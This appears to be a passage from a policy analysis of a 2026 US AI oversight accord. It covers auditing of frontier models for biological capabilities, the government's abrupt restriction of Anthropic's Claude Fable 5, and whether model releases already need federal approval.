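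They also agreed to announce, by the December deadline, a timetable for technical controls in areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity". According to the White House statement, as quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, these controls are meant to keep models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways. That purpose fits hacking well but has little to do with a person using Heron to make a pathogen.

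Heron's result could pass from the internal team to the auditor and then to the board committee without reaching the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method, so auditors might also disagree about what to measure. The companies promise to meet regularly to set standards, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns. It also notes that the accord mentions turning its steps into law only "over time".

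A government report could still add a biological threshold to this arrangement. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to coordinate federal AI policy and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They answer directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

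None of the four runs a health agency, so they will need biosecurity specialists to help write their report if they want it to cover biology properly. Its most useful addition to the accord would be a duty to tell a named official when an auditor or a company's own team finds a dangerous biological capability.

### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

The government's handling of Fable in June shows what can happen without such a procedure. SecureBio's explanation is that officials feared users could get around the safeguards. That does not quite fit the reported demand that Anthropic bar foreign nationals, since an American criminal could exploit weak safeguards just as easily. Officials may have been worried mainly about foreign governments, or they may just have used the most readily available legal power.

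Official test results do not establish the cause either, because they apparently had little influence on the decision. SecureBio complains that officials had no system for making such decisions with "clarity on the 'why'".

The reported 90-minute deadline also gave Anthropic little chance to do only what the department had asked. A company cannot check the nationality of all its users in that time, so Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone. With several days' notice, it might have repaired the safeguards or started checking identities while most customers kept their access.

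If officials had similar fears about Heron's biological capabilities, a settled procedure would require them to tell the developer which safeguard had failed, what evidence they had, how long the developer had to respond and what would end the restriction. They could keep the hazardous details confidential. In an emergency, the developer might have to suspend the model within hours, but officials would then have to give it a written explanation and a prompt review. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would first have had to convince a judge.

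### Whether releases already need approval

Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The events of June partly support this. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Anthropic took Fable offline after the Commerce Department's demand. The records Protect Democracy requested include 28 messages naming approved trusted partners, which suggests officials also help decide who gets a model early.

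But a licence would apply to every developer within its scope, and Section 3 expressly authorises no such requirement. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, and a company can decline to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic may have complied because they feared export controls or wanted good relations with the government. Such pressure works best on large American companies with a lot to lose.

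The clearest test would be for a developer to release a covered model over officials' objections. If the developer faced no consequences, approval would not be necessary in practice. Neither case in June tests this, because OpenAI accepted the limits and Anthropic complied.

The claim is therefore partly right. The administration can delay or narrow some releases, but it has not shown that every frontier model needs its permission. Heron's developer could publish the model on 1 March without breaking Section 3, and the Commerce Department could still call the developer that afternoon. A licensing law would require the developer to get permission, but Congress could also use the law to entitle it to a published standard, a deadline for the answer and a way to appeal.
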